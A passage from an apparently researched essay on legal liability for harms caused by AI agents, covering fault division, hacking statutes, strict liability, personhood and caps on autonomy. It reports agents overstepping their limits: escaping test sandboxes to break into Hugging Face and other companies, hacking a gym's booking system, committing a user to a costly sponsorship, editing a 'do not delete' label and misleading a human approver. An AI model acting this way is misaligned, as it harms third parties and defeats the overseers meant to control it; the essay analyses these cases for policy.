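Under proportionate liability, also called several liability, the supplier collects $500,000 from the retailer and $200,000 from the deletion company, and loses the remaining $300,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $1 million from either solvent company, even the deletion company, which was only 20% at fault.

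The company that pays can usually ask the other for a contribution. Nguyen and colleagues note that American courts and statutes that reallocate a missing share mostly do so in proportion to fault. On that basis, the retailer would pay about $714,000 and the deletion company about $286,000. This is hard on the deletion company, which pays $86,000 more than its share because of a start-up it may never have heard of. But leaving the supplier to bear the missing share would be harder on the supplier, which did nothing wrong and had no say in who joined the chain.

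Many states compromise by making a defendant pay for the others only if its own share of fault is large enough, commonly 50% or 51%. With a 51% threshold, the retailer falls just short and doesn't have to pay for the others, so the supplier is back to $700,000. Long chains make it more likely that no defendant reaches the threshold. If ten companies each bear 10% of the fault, none of them does, and the victim loses $100,000 for each one that goes bankrupt. This is one of the clearest ways delegation between agents could widen the liability gap, and it depends on the rule for dividing damages, not on anything about AI.

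Legislators are taking different approaches. The EU's product liability directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination claims.

### How jurors move the blame

In America, a jury often sets shares of fault like the 50, 30 and 20 here. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives some idea of how jurors might do this. Participants divided fault first with the AI system included and then without it. Each participant read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Before a third round, the researchers explained the rules for dividing damages, and a calculator showed participants how their percentages would affect what the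 victim received.

Participants blamed the AI system more often in stories where the company that deployed it had contributed to the harm. Three of those who blamed it gave identical first answers about the manuscript but different answers when the AI system was no longer involved.

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
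| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI system's whole share to the company that deployed it. Participant B kept the other three shares roughly in proportion to one another. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. On a loss of $1 million, a victim whose share rises from 10% to 25% loses another $150,000. The victim can't recover that money through joint and several liability, because the victim's own share is deducted first.

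The study found that blame shifted to the victim or the user between 27% and 73% of the time, depending on whether answers like participant B's are counted. The lower figure leaves them out and counts only shifts that, like participant C's, go beyond keeping everyone's blame in proportion. The lower figure is the better measure of unfairness to victims and users, because using the higher one means assuming that the deploying company should absorb all the shifted blame.

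The study has no comparison group that answered twice with the AI system kept in both times, so some of the shift may just be people changing their minds. It also treats the developer and deployer as one company and has only one AI system per story. Carro and Lagnado found that people blame a user less for causing a loss when the AI consists of two parts, which suggests that longer chains would change the shares again.

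Learning the rules made little difference. Among participants who had learned about a threshold that affected who paid, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that jurors would seldom invent fault just to make a rich defendant pay. They propose joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, and note that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for toxic substances.

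### Finding the point of departure

*Acting with AI*, published in June 2026, proposes dividing fault by reading the log of what the user and the agent did. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay for the sponsorship, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

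The proposal sorts each harmful step by how it relates to the user's plan. If the user controls every step, the AI is a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, the two are planning together, and the user resembles a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent replaces the user's goal with another, it has drifted, like an employee who abandons a delivery to run a private errand, which the law calls a frolic. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

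The sponsorship was a means to the goal the man had set, so it counts as joint planning. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could commit him to large payments without a spending limit or a request for approval. The man would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent sign contracts at its own discretion.

Oddly, this scheme would apply its strictest rule to developers when an agent drifts from its task, but a more lenient one when a misaligned agent cheats to complete it. An agent that edits a "do not delete" label to lower a storage bill is still pursuing the user's goal, so its developer would avoid the strict rule for drift. The attack on Hugging Face was likewise a means of passing a test.

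The comparisons with contractors and employees are also incomplete. When a client or employer escapes liability, the victim can usually sue the contractor or employee who did the damage. The proposal would make the developer liable in that person's place. This may be good policy, but the old cases do not require it.

*Acting with AI* acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against real judgments. It also acknowledges that the company most likely to be sued often holds the logs, so it proposes that courts hold missing or doctored logs against whoever was supposed to keep them. It leaves chains of several agents largely to future work. For defendants who cannot pay, it falls back on strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds.

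The supplier would need all of this at once. The sorting agent's log contains the note about the unclear owner, the coordinating agent's log shows whether the note arrived, and the deletion agent's log only lists files. If the bankrupt start-up's servers no longer exist, the retailer can say that it never received a warning. Treating the missing log as evidence against the start-up would only shift more of the fault to the one company that can't pay.

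## Whether developers should answer for goals they did not intend

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but usually only if done intentionally. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions a man in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. If the man had done this himself, he could have been in trouble with the police. But he had only asked for a place, and the agent's developer presumably wanted it to book classes the ordinary way, so perhaps nobody is criminally responsible for the break-in.

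### Why hacking laws fit badly

Under the U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the offence that best fits the attack on Hugging Face is intentionally breaking into a computer and taking information from it. Someone who intentionally breaks in can face a longer sentence for doing damage recklessly than for doing it by accident, but carelessly letting an agent break in is not an offence. Victims can sue under the Act only if somebody has violated it, and they cannot sue under it for negligent software design, so it would not help Hugging Face against a developer that was merely careless.

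Other American hacking laws have similar limits. According to Kerr, a specialist in computer crime, most require offenders to know both that they are gaining access and that they lack permission.

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offender need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone who told agents to break into whatever they could find would be guilty. OpenAI's staff, however, meant their agents to attack practice targets. The Act's more serious offences cover recklessness about damage, and one carries up to 14 years in prison, or life in the worst cases. But the offender must still know that the act itself is unauthorised, and a company is entitled to start a test on its own servers.

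*OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in British law. It raises the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm.

### The Morris worm

People who think OpenAI should face charges sometimes point to Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell who released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet in November 1988. Morris wanted to show how weak the network's security was, and he meant the worm to spread quietly. It checked each computer for an existing copy and normally left if it found one. Programmers might fake a copy to keep the worm out, so Morris made it copy itself anyway every seventh time. He badly underestimated how often it would run this check, and copies piled up until machines at universities, military sites and medical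 research centres crashed. The clean-up cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

A jury convicted Morris, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that he had never meant to do damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into the computers. He had designed the worm to do that, partly by guessing passwords.

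Morris and OpenAI both lost control of software that broke into other people's machines. But Morris expected break-ins and misjudged how much harm they would do, while OpenAI's staff apparently expected none outside the test. A closer parallel to OpenAI's case would be a student who built a worm to attack computers in his own laboratory, then lost control of it when it reached the internet through a security flaw. Convicting him would be difficult because, as the Second Circuit noted, Congress deliberately left "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access out of the offense.

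Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a consensus that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic probably violated the Act, partly because no human decided to break in. It also quotes a more cynical suggestion that the Justice Department might be more eager to bring charges if the agents had come from a Chinese company.

### Recklessness and wilful blindness

A legislature could make it a crime to run an agent recklessly, meaning knowing that it might well break into other people's computers and without a good reason to take that risk. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted a break-in, but they would still have to find someone who knew enough about the risk. At OpenAI, the responders who let the June run continue apparently knew more than the leaders who had to decide whether to restart testing in July.

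Prosecuting the company instead would only partly solve this. In 1987 a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees of a bank knew, but courts have been more reluctant to combine several people's innocent intentions into a guilty one. An offence of recklessness would therefore close part of the culpability gap, but it would also give executives a reason to ask fewer questions.

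The doctrine of wilful blindness covers people who avoid asking. In 2011 the US Supreme Court set a demanding test for it, under which a person must believe that something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on the hacking tests, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it wanted to avoid learning about a break-in. Wilful blindness also substitutes for knowledge, not intent, so it is more useful under California's hacking statute, which mostly requires a defendant to act knowingly, than under a federal offence that requires intentional access.

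### Paying for a chosen risk

A developer that did not intend its AI agent's break-in has not committed burglary, and punishing the developer as a burglar would be unjust. Making the developer pay for the damage is easier to defend.

In *Powell v. Fall*, an English case from 1880, sparks from a steam traction engine set fire to a farmer's hay. The engine met the legal standards of the time and nobody had driven it carelessly, but its owner had to pay anyway. The court reasoned that the owner of a profitable but dangerous machine should compensate people for the damage it does, and that a machine whose earnings cannot cover the damage is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

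AI developers are in a similar position to the engine's owner. OpenAI chose to train a persistent agent and test how well it could hack, and it stood to profit from better models. Hugging Face had no say in those decisions. OpenAI could also do more than anyone else to reduce the risk, by changing the training, watching the agents or not running the test. A developer that has to pay for harm even when no court can identify a precaution it failed to take has a reason to look for new precautions. That incentive matters a great deal for misalignment, because the most effective precautions may not exist yet.

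However, such a rule seems to treat bad luck as guilt. Suppose two developers take identical care, and each has a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage this year. If only one causes the damage, it alone has to pay, although it behaved no worse than the other. That would be an indefensible way to assign blame, but it is less troubling as a way to assign costs, because both developers could have bought insurance for about $100,000 plus the insurer's margin, and luck would then have made little difference to either. This reply fails if the risk is so large or uncertain that nobody will insure it.

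The costs also fall on careful developers whose products do a lot of good. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes even though it cannot collect payment for all the good it does. A diagnostic model might earn its developer $20 million a year and do patients $100 million of good and $30 million of harm, the latter through mistakes that reasonable care could not have prevented. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would lose $10 million a year and probably withdraw the model, although patients were $70 million better off with it. Under the reasoning in *Powell*, the model should be withdrawn even though most people would want to keep it.

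Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could target these subsidies precisely enough. A general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a useful feature that might lead to a lawsuit.

This objection is weaker when an agent attacks a stranger's computers. A strict rule limited to such attacks would not cover honest misdiagnoses. A rule for dangerous abilities in general would be harder to write, because people who defend computers also need to find flaws in code.

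### A careful developer and a damaged gym

A variation on the Australian story shows where the main proposals differ. The developer of a booking agent takes every precaution that anyone knows of. It runs hundreds of thousands of test bookings, pays outsiders to attack the agent, limits its permissions and monitors it after release. A customer asks for a place in a full class. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the gym's system, uses it to remove somebody from the class and corrupts the membership records. The developer stops the agent within minutes, but repairing the records costs the gym $40,000. (Product liability, which is strict only in part, might not cover a business's loss of this kind.)

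Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules about intention could let people who act through AI escape liability. They propose an objective standard, under which courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

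Their justification is that the law considers people's states of mind largely to protect their liberty. To convict someone of making threats online, for instance, American prosecutors have to show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. Otherwise, fear of prosecution might stop people from saying lawful things. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution cannot stop it from speaking.

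This is convincing about the program, which cannot be imprisoned. But an engineer charged with hacking could be, so there would again be a reason to ask what she knew. Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, not hacking, and their approach is more attractive in civil cases like those.

They also assume that today's AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. All of them would still hold people and companies responsible for what the agent did, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem.

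This approach leaves unclear whether the gym would get its $40,000. Ayres and Balkin write that people who use AI should be responsible when its risks materialise, much as principals answer for their agents. On that principle somebody owes the gym money, although it could be the customer. But in their defamation example, a model's designers are liable only if they were negligent, and in their copyright example, a company that took reasonable steps to prevent copying would get a safe harbour. If similar standards applied to the gym's loss, a careful developer would pay nothing.

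They also argue that people should not generally be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. A negligence rule makes this hard to prevent, because a careful employer can still be vicariously liable for a human booking assistant but would not be liable for an AI one.

**Strict liability with punitive damages.** Gabriel Weil would make the developer pay the $40,000. His Noema magazine article *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI with blasting rock or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. The developer did nothing wrong in this case, but the gym would not need to prove fault.

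The more unusual part of Weil's proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is that courts should add punitive damages in smaller cases, so that developers pay in advance for disasters too large to compensate. The Noema article points out that if an AI system killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Any further harm would cost the company nothing, so it would have no financial reason to prevent it.

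Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If there is also a 1 in 20 chance that the same flaw will cause a small incident like the one at the gym, punitive damages of $18 billion for that incident would add the missing $900 million to the developer's expected loss.

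The booking agent's developer could therefore owe billions for a $40,000 accident, even if it took every known precaution. Weil would reduce the award if preventing the small harm would have done little to prevent the large one. Even so, the objection to punishment without fault is most persuasive here, although it might be fairer to call the payment a surcharge. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts have no agreed way to do.

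In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that current American law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and $18 billion is 450,000 times what the gym lost. Weil also accepts that developers might work hard to eliminate small, embarrassing incidents while doing little about the catastrophic risk, and that the scheme can deter only disasters that smaller incidents are likely to precede.

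A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil also describes a requirement to carry liability insurance, which would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurance would suit a careful developer better than a huge damages award, because the developer would know the price before releasing the agent and could decide whether the agent was worth it.

**Ordinary negligence.** The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while people are still working out what reasonable safety practice is. Calo thinks negligence law can nevertheless push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.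 His view on strict liability is mainly a prediction about what courts will do, so it can be correct even if strict liability would be fairer.

If Calo is right, the gym will probably have to bear the $40,000 itself. Courts could make its claim easier to bring. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan would let jurors find negligence when an agent does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it, even without other evidence of carelessness. A bolder rule would require the developer to prove it was careful. Either rule would help against a developer that kept poor records or refused to explain itself, but the booking agent's developer has good records and would probably win.

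The lawyer Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The answer matters a good deal because present methods cannot reliably detect a bad goal, so careful developers cannot count on their agents rarely doing harm. The developer chose the risk and hoped to profit from it, while the gym did neither. Strict liability for the $40,000 therefore seems fairer than leaving the loss with the gym, so long as the developer can insure against such claims. This reasoning does not justify the $18 billion or calling the developer a criminal.

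### Suing the agent

A more radical proposal would let the gym sue the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Human beings are legal persons because of what they are, and the law only recognises that status. A company is a legal person because the law made it one, as a convenient way to arrange rights and liabilities among people. The second kind is the relevant one as a remedy for the gym.

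The main objection is that an agent has no money of its own, whereas a company can usually pay its debts from investment or earnings. If the developer could register its booking agent as a separate legal person and give it $10,000, the gym would collect $10,000 and lose the other $30,000. The developer might then have the same protection as a shareholder in a bankrupt company. A legislature could require every agent to have more money or insurance, but the developer or the customer would most likely have to provide it, and the result would resemble strict liability up to a limit.

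Punishing the agent would also achieve little. It has no money to pay a fine, and its developer can replace a deleted copy in seconds.

Under the old English rule of deodand, which treated objects a little like defendants, the Crown could claim an object that had caused a death, or its value. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, after juries began imposing large deodands on railway engines. The rule had worked as a penalty only because the engines were valuable and their owners wanted to keep them.

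In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating AI agents. For two thousand years, the law has given legal personality to nonhuman entities, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent can act without such a person, and giving it legal personality would not create one.

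Lawmakers can also set standards for AI agents without making them legal persons. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to design agents that obey human laws. If a booking agent hacked a gym's systems, the gym could point to a rule the agent had broken and still seek compensation from a company.

Personhood seems most useful for an agent that has money but no traceable owner, such as one that trades cryptocurrency from a rented server. Even then, courts may not need it. Alexander and colleagues describe how American courts hear cases against property when its owner is absent or unknown. A 1941 case was against eleven and a quarter dozen packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and the court did not have to treat the powders as a person. A court could seize an agent's cryptocurrency in much the same way if someone obtained the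 keys.

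## Whether responsibility gaps justify limits on autonomy

Compensation and punishment come after an agent has done damage. Another approach is an autonomy cap, a legal limit on what an agent may do without human approval, which legislators set before any harm occurs. In the cloud storage example, a cap might forbid any agent to delete a file permanently until a person has agreed. One argument for caps relies on responsibility gaps:

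1. It is wrong to deploy a system if nobody can answer for the harm it does.
2. Sufficiently autonomous agents are systems of that kind.
3. So the law should limit agents' autonomy in advance.

### The argument about autonomous weapons

This reasoning comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has identified the soldiers correctly, but perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the war crime.

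The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts blaming the officer when a weapon is merely unreliable, but thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. Putting the aircraft on trial would be pointless because only something that can suffer can be punished.

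Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to be fully responsible. Using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Sparrow believes that an army owes even its enemies somebody who can answer for their deaths, and that denying them this means treating them "like vermin". He therefore concludes that deploying the weapons would be unethical.

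Sparrow accepts that nobody can justly be held responsible for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons that typically have this result. By that standard, one unexplained deletion would not count against the retailer's agent. Supporters of a cap on autonomy would have to show that usually nobody can justly be held responsible for what such agents do, and the known cases don't support that. Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot, and OpenAI is the obvious defendant for the attack on Hugging Face.

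### Gaps that may be acceptable

The first premise is much more plausible for killing than for deleting files. A dead soldier's family may be entitled to know who decided to kill him and why, but the supplier mainly wants $100,000. People also accept some products that occasionally cause harm that is nobody's fault. A well-tested drug can have a side effect that no trial could have revealed. Few people would ban new drugs for that reason, although governments do require trials.

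By 2016 Sparrow had a different objection, that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for enemy soldiers. In reply, *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues that they are no different in this way from weapons armies already accept. Neither position gives much reason to restrict an agent that manages cloud storage.

The legal scholar John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are worth having when every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty whatever she does, and other people may blame her unfairly. The hospital could spare doctors this guilt and blame by letting a reliable machine choose, but only if people don't then look for someone to blame. For serious unexpected harm, Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay victims without making any individual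 liable.

Danaher discusses an objection from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci that managers who hand a decision to a machine remain just as responsible for the result. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not, and that people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices. Neither view helps the argument for limiting autonomy, since Di Nucci's implies that there is no responsibility gap and Danaher's implies that the gap may be worth keeping.

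But Danaher's argument would excuse very little of what agents did in 2026. He limits it to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, and he accepts that companies might falsely claim to face a dilemma to avoid responsibility. Deleting the drawings was not a tragic choice, because the agent could have moved them to cheaper storage. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability.

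### Closing the gap by statute

A legislature can make the second premise false, at least for compensation, by specifying who must pay. Sparrow's argument depends partly on the unfairness of convicting a blameless officer of a war crime. Ordering an insured company to pay $100,000 for a deletion it did not intend is a much smaller burden and may not be unfair.

Britain has taken this approach with self-driving cars. According to Interface, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the manufacturer or software developer directly liable for offences that result from how the vehicle drives itself. A 2018 statute covers compensation through insurance. Neither law sets a maximum level of autonomy, although the 2024 Act requires self-driving vehicles to be officially authorised before they go on the road. When Interface published its brief in April 2025, no such vehicles were in use on British roads,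 so there was little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

Agents have no comparable system of authorisation. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose and oversee their agents carefully. Otherwise, people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents, believing that somebody else would pay for any damage.

The non-profit LASST's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack reflects similar thinking. Lotz reports that its founder told Axios he wants "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. Such mechanisms could leave agents as autonomous as they are now.

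A statute of this kind would still leave any culpability gap open. Whether that gap justifies a cap on autonomy depends on the harm. If an agent deletes some files and the victim gets full compensation, the lack of a culprit is a weak reason to restrict every similar agent, but Sparrow's concern is much harder to dismiss when an agent kills somebody.

### A ban based on risk

A more recent proposal to restrict autonomy relies mainly on risk. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give up to an agent, the more danger they face. (Seventeen months after they published it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.)

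Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much the AI model controls the program around it. At the lowest of their five levels, the program displays what the model writes. At the third, the model chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth it also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They oppose only the fifth level. Below it, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code may get around such limits in ways nobody foresaw.

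They accept that autonomy has benefits. An agent could guide a blind person through a busy staircase, or a robot could defuse a bomb. But they see no clear benefit in full autonomy, and they give an example of why people should keep some control. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

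This is a better argument for a cap than the argument from gaps, because preventing a disaster is worthwhile even if somebody would be held responsible for it afterwards. But the evidence is limited. Mitchell and colleagues drew on research, surveys, news articles and companies' product descriptions, which can suggest how agents might do harm but not how often they will. Their claim about benefits is also badly out of date, since programmers now routinely use agents that write and run code.

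They could reply that those agents work within limits people have set, whereas a fully autonomous agent can go beyond them. But this distinction makes a ban hard to apply in advance. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in their sandboxes, so before they escaped, a regulator reading the test plan would probably have classed them as semi-autonomous.

Caps also make agents less useful, especially when the caps are broad. In the earlier example, requiring approval for permanent deletions cost each customer $10 a year and prevented $25 in losses. Suppose the law instead required approval for every action, and the agent took 2,000 actions to finish a job. At 15 seconds each, the manager would spend more than eight hours approving them, and might as well do the job herself. At $60 an hour, her time would cost $500, to prevent losses that average only $50 a year.

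### When a company cannot pay

Liability can also fail to prevent harm even when everybody knows who is responsible. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were for $30,000, because that is all she can lose.

An AI developer with $1 billion in assets might deploy agents that have a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so a $50 million precaution that removes the risk is worth taking. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion in assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million. By skipping the precaution, it saves $40 million on average and leaves everyone else with an expected loss of $90 million.

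If the disaster happens, at least $9 billion of the victims' losses will go uncompensated. The agents' autonomy did not create this liability gap, since the same calculation would apply to a chemical plant. The case for regulation here rests on the developer's weak incentive to take care, so it would be just as strong if a court could easily identify the developer as responsible.

A developer with more than $5 billion would take this precaution, because 1% of its assets would exceed the cost. Richer companies face the same problem when the risks are larger, as the $100 billion developer did in the earlier example of punitive damages. At the other extreme, *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal help, have little money and often limit their liability by contract. Many of their customers use AI because they can't afford a lawyer, so they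 can hardly afford to sue.

Shavell notes that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose an $8 million precaution would halve the risk for the developer with $1 billion. Under strict liability, its expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so it would not spend the $8 million. Under negligence, if courts regarded the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing, so spending $8 million would save it an expected $10 million. This is a reason to be wary of relying on strict liability for disasters that a company could not pay for, provided courts can work out which precautions to expect.

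Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation, two of which often favour liability for AI agents. The first is that developers usually know more about their agents than a regulator does, so they are better placed to choose precautions. The second is administrative cost. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers and other costs for every dollar a victim receives. However, it incurs those costs only when something has gone wrong, whereas a regulator also has to inspect careful companies.

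The other two considerations are whether the company can pay and whether anyone will sue it. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them. In theory, courts could make up for victims who don't sue by raising damages for those who do. If only one victim in four sues, each one who does should receive four times the loss. But raising damages doesn't help when the company can't pay for even the original loss.

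Regulators make mistakes too, and may require the wrong precautions. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. For AI agents, that suggests leaving most cases of lost files to the courts and setting rules in advance for agents that could shut down a hospital or power grid. The rules would then depend more on how much damage an agent could do than on how long it runs without supervision.

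### Forms that limits could take

Under some limits, a person or company would still be able to properly answer for an agent's actions. Other limits might leave only someone who approved those actions without understanding them. The table applies five proposals to the retailer's agent. Compulsory insurance could restrict which agents companies can afford to use, though it is not strictly a cap.

| Proposal | What it would mean for the agent | Who would answer for a deletion |
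|---|---|---|
| Human approval for listed acts | A person must agree to each permanent deletion | The approver, if she understood the request |
| Limits on permissions or running time | The agent cannot delete permanently, or must stop after an hour | Whoever lifted the limit |
| Licensing by autonomy level | A regulator must authorise the agent before sale | The company that holds the licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Somebody must insure against damage to strangers | An insurer would pay, but there might be nobody to blame |
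| A halt to development | The developer cannot build a more capable version | The same people as now |

**Human approval.** Suppose the agent asks the manager to approve the removal of 4,000 "duplicates" that include the supplier's drawings, and she clicks yes. She is now on record as having approved the deletion, but the agent misled her, and blaming her could draw attention away from the software company. Danaher cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

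Sparrow raised a similar worry about fighter pilots who decide whether to fire based on symbols a computer produces from radar data. He also expected militaries to eventually stop requiring human approval for weapons, because a side that waits for a person to decide will lose to one that doesn't. A retailer may feel similar pressure from competitors to remove human approval, but a law that binds all of them reduces that pressure.

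Approval is more meaningful if few acts require it and the approver gets information from a source other than the agent. The cloud provider could show the manager that the supplier created the files and labelled them "do not delete". If she still approved the deletion, she would deserve much of the blame.

**Limits on permissions or running time.** These limits work even when nobody is paying attention. If the cloud provider blocks permanent deletion unless a named manager unlocks it, unlocking it is a choice she can answer for, even if she is asleep when the agent acts. Limits on running time are much cruder and would not have saved PocketOS's database.

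A capable agent may also get around its limits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers it an open question whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. Someone who set a sensible limit that an agent then broke might have a good defence, so the limit would not guarantee that anyone could be held responsible.

**Licensing by autonomy level.** Interface raises the possibility of requiring authorisation for agents at its highest autonomy level when they work in high-risk or open-ended settings. The levels depend on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside systems it can reach. A licence would identify a company that had accepted responsibility before anything went wrong. That responsibility would be more than nominal as long as the company could still control the agent. Interface also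 hopes treating the levels differently would encourage developers to build in approval steps so that their agents stay at a lower level.

However, Interface acknowledges that researchers have yet to develop good benchmarks for autonomy. Autonomy is harder to measure in an agent than in a car, which has one main job, because the same agent may book flights and edit a database. A developer could also get a licence for an agent that asks permission, then let customers turn off the requests. British law on self-driving cars addresses a related problem by requiring adequate warning before a person must take back control. An agent that sent the manager a question at 3 a.m. and treated her silence as consent would fail that standard.

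**Compulsory insurance.** If the developer with $1 billion in assets had to insure against the full $10 billion in harm, a fair premium would be $100 million without the $50 million precaution and close to nothing with it, so the developer would take the precaution. But an insurer that couldn't check whether the developer had taken it would charge the same either way, and the developer would save $50 million by doing nothing. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful than they would be without insurance, because they no longer risk their own assets. Checking may be hard, given that two outside researchers needed three weeks and deep access to test OpenAI's monitoring.

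Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few major developers. A specialist insurer would provide the cover, ideally one that the developers owned jointly, and a developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. Joint ownership would give each company a reason to care about the others' safety, since it would share their losses. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from such a rule.

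Compulsory insurance could also unintentionally become a ban. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care providers unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. If insurers reacted to AI the same way, small developers might have to close even if their agents were fairly safe.

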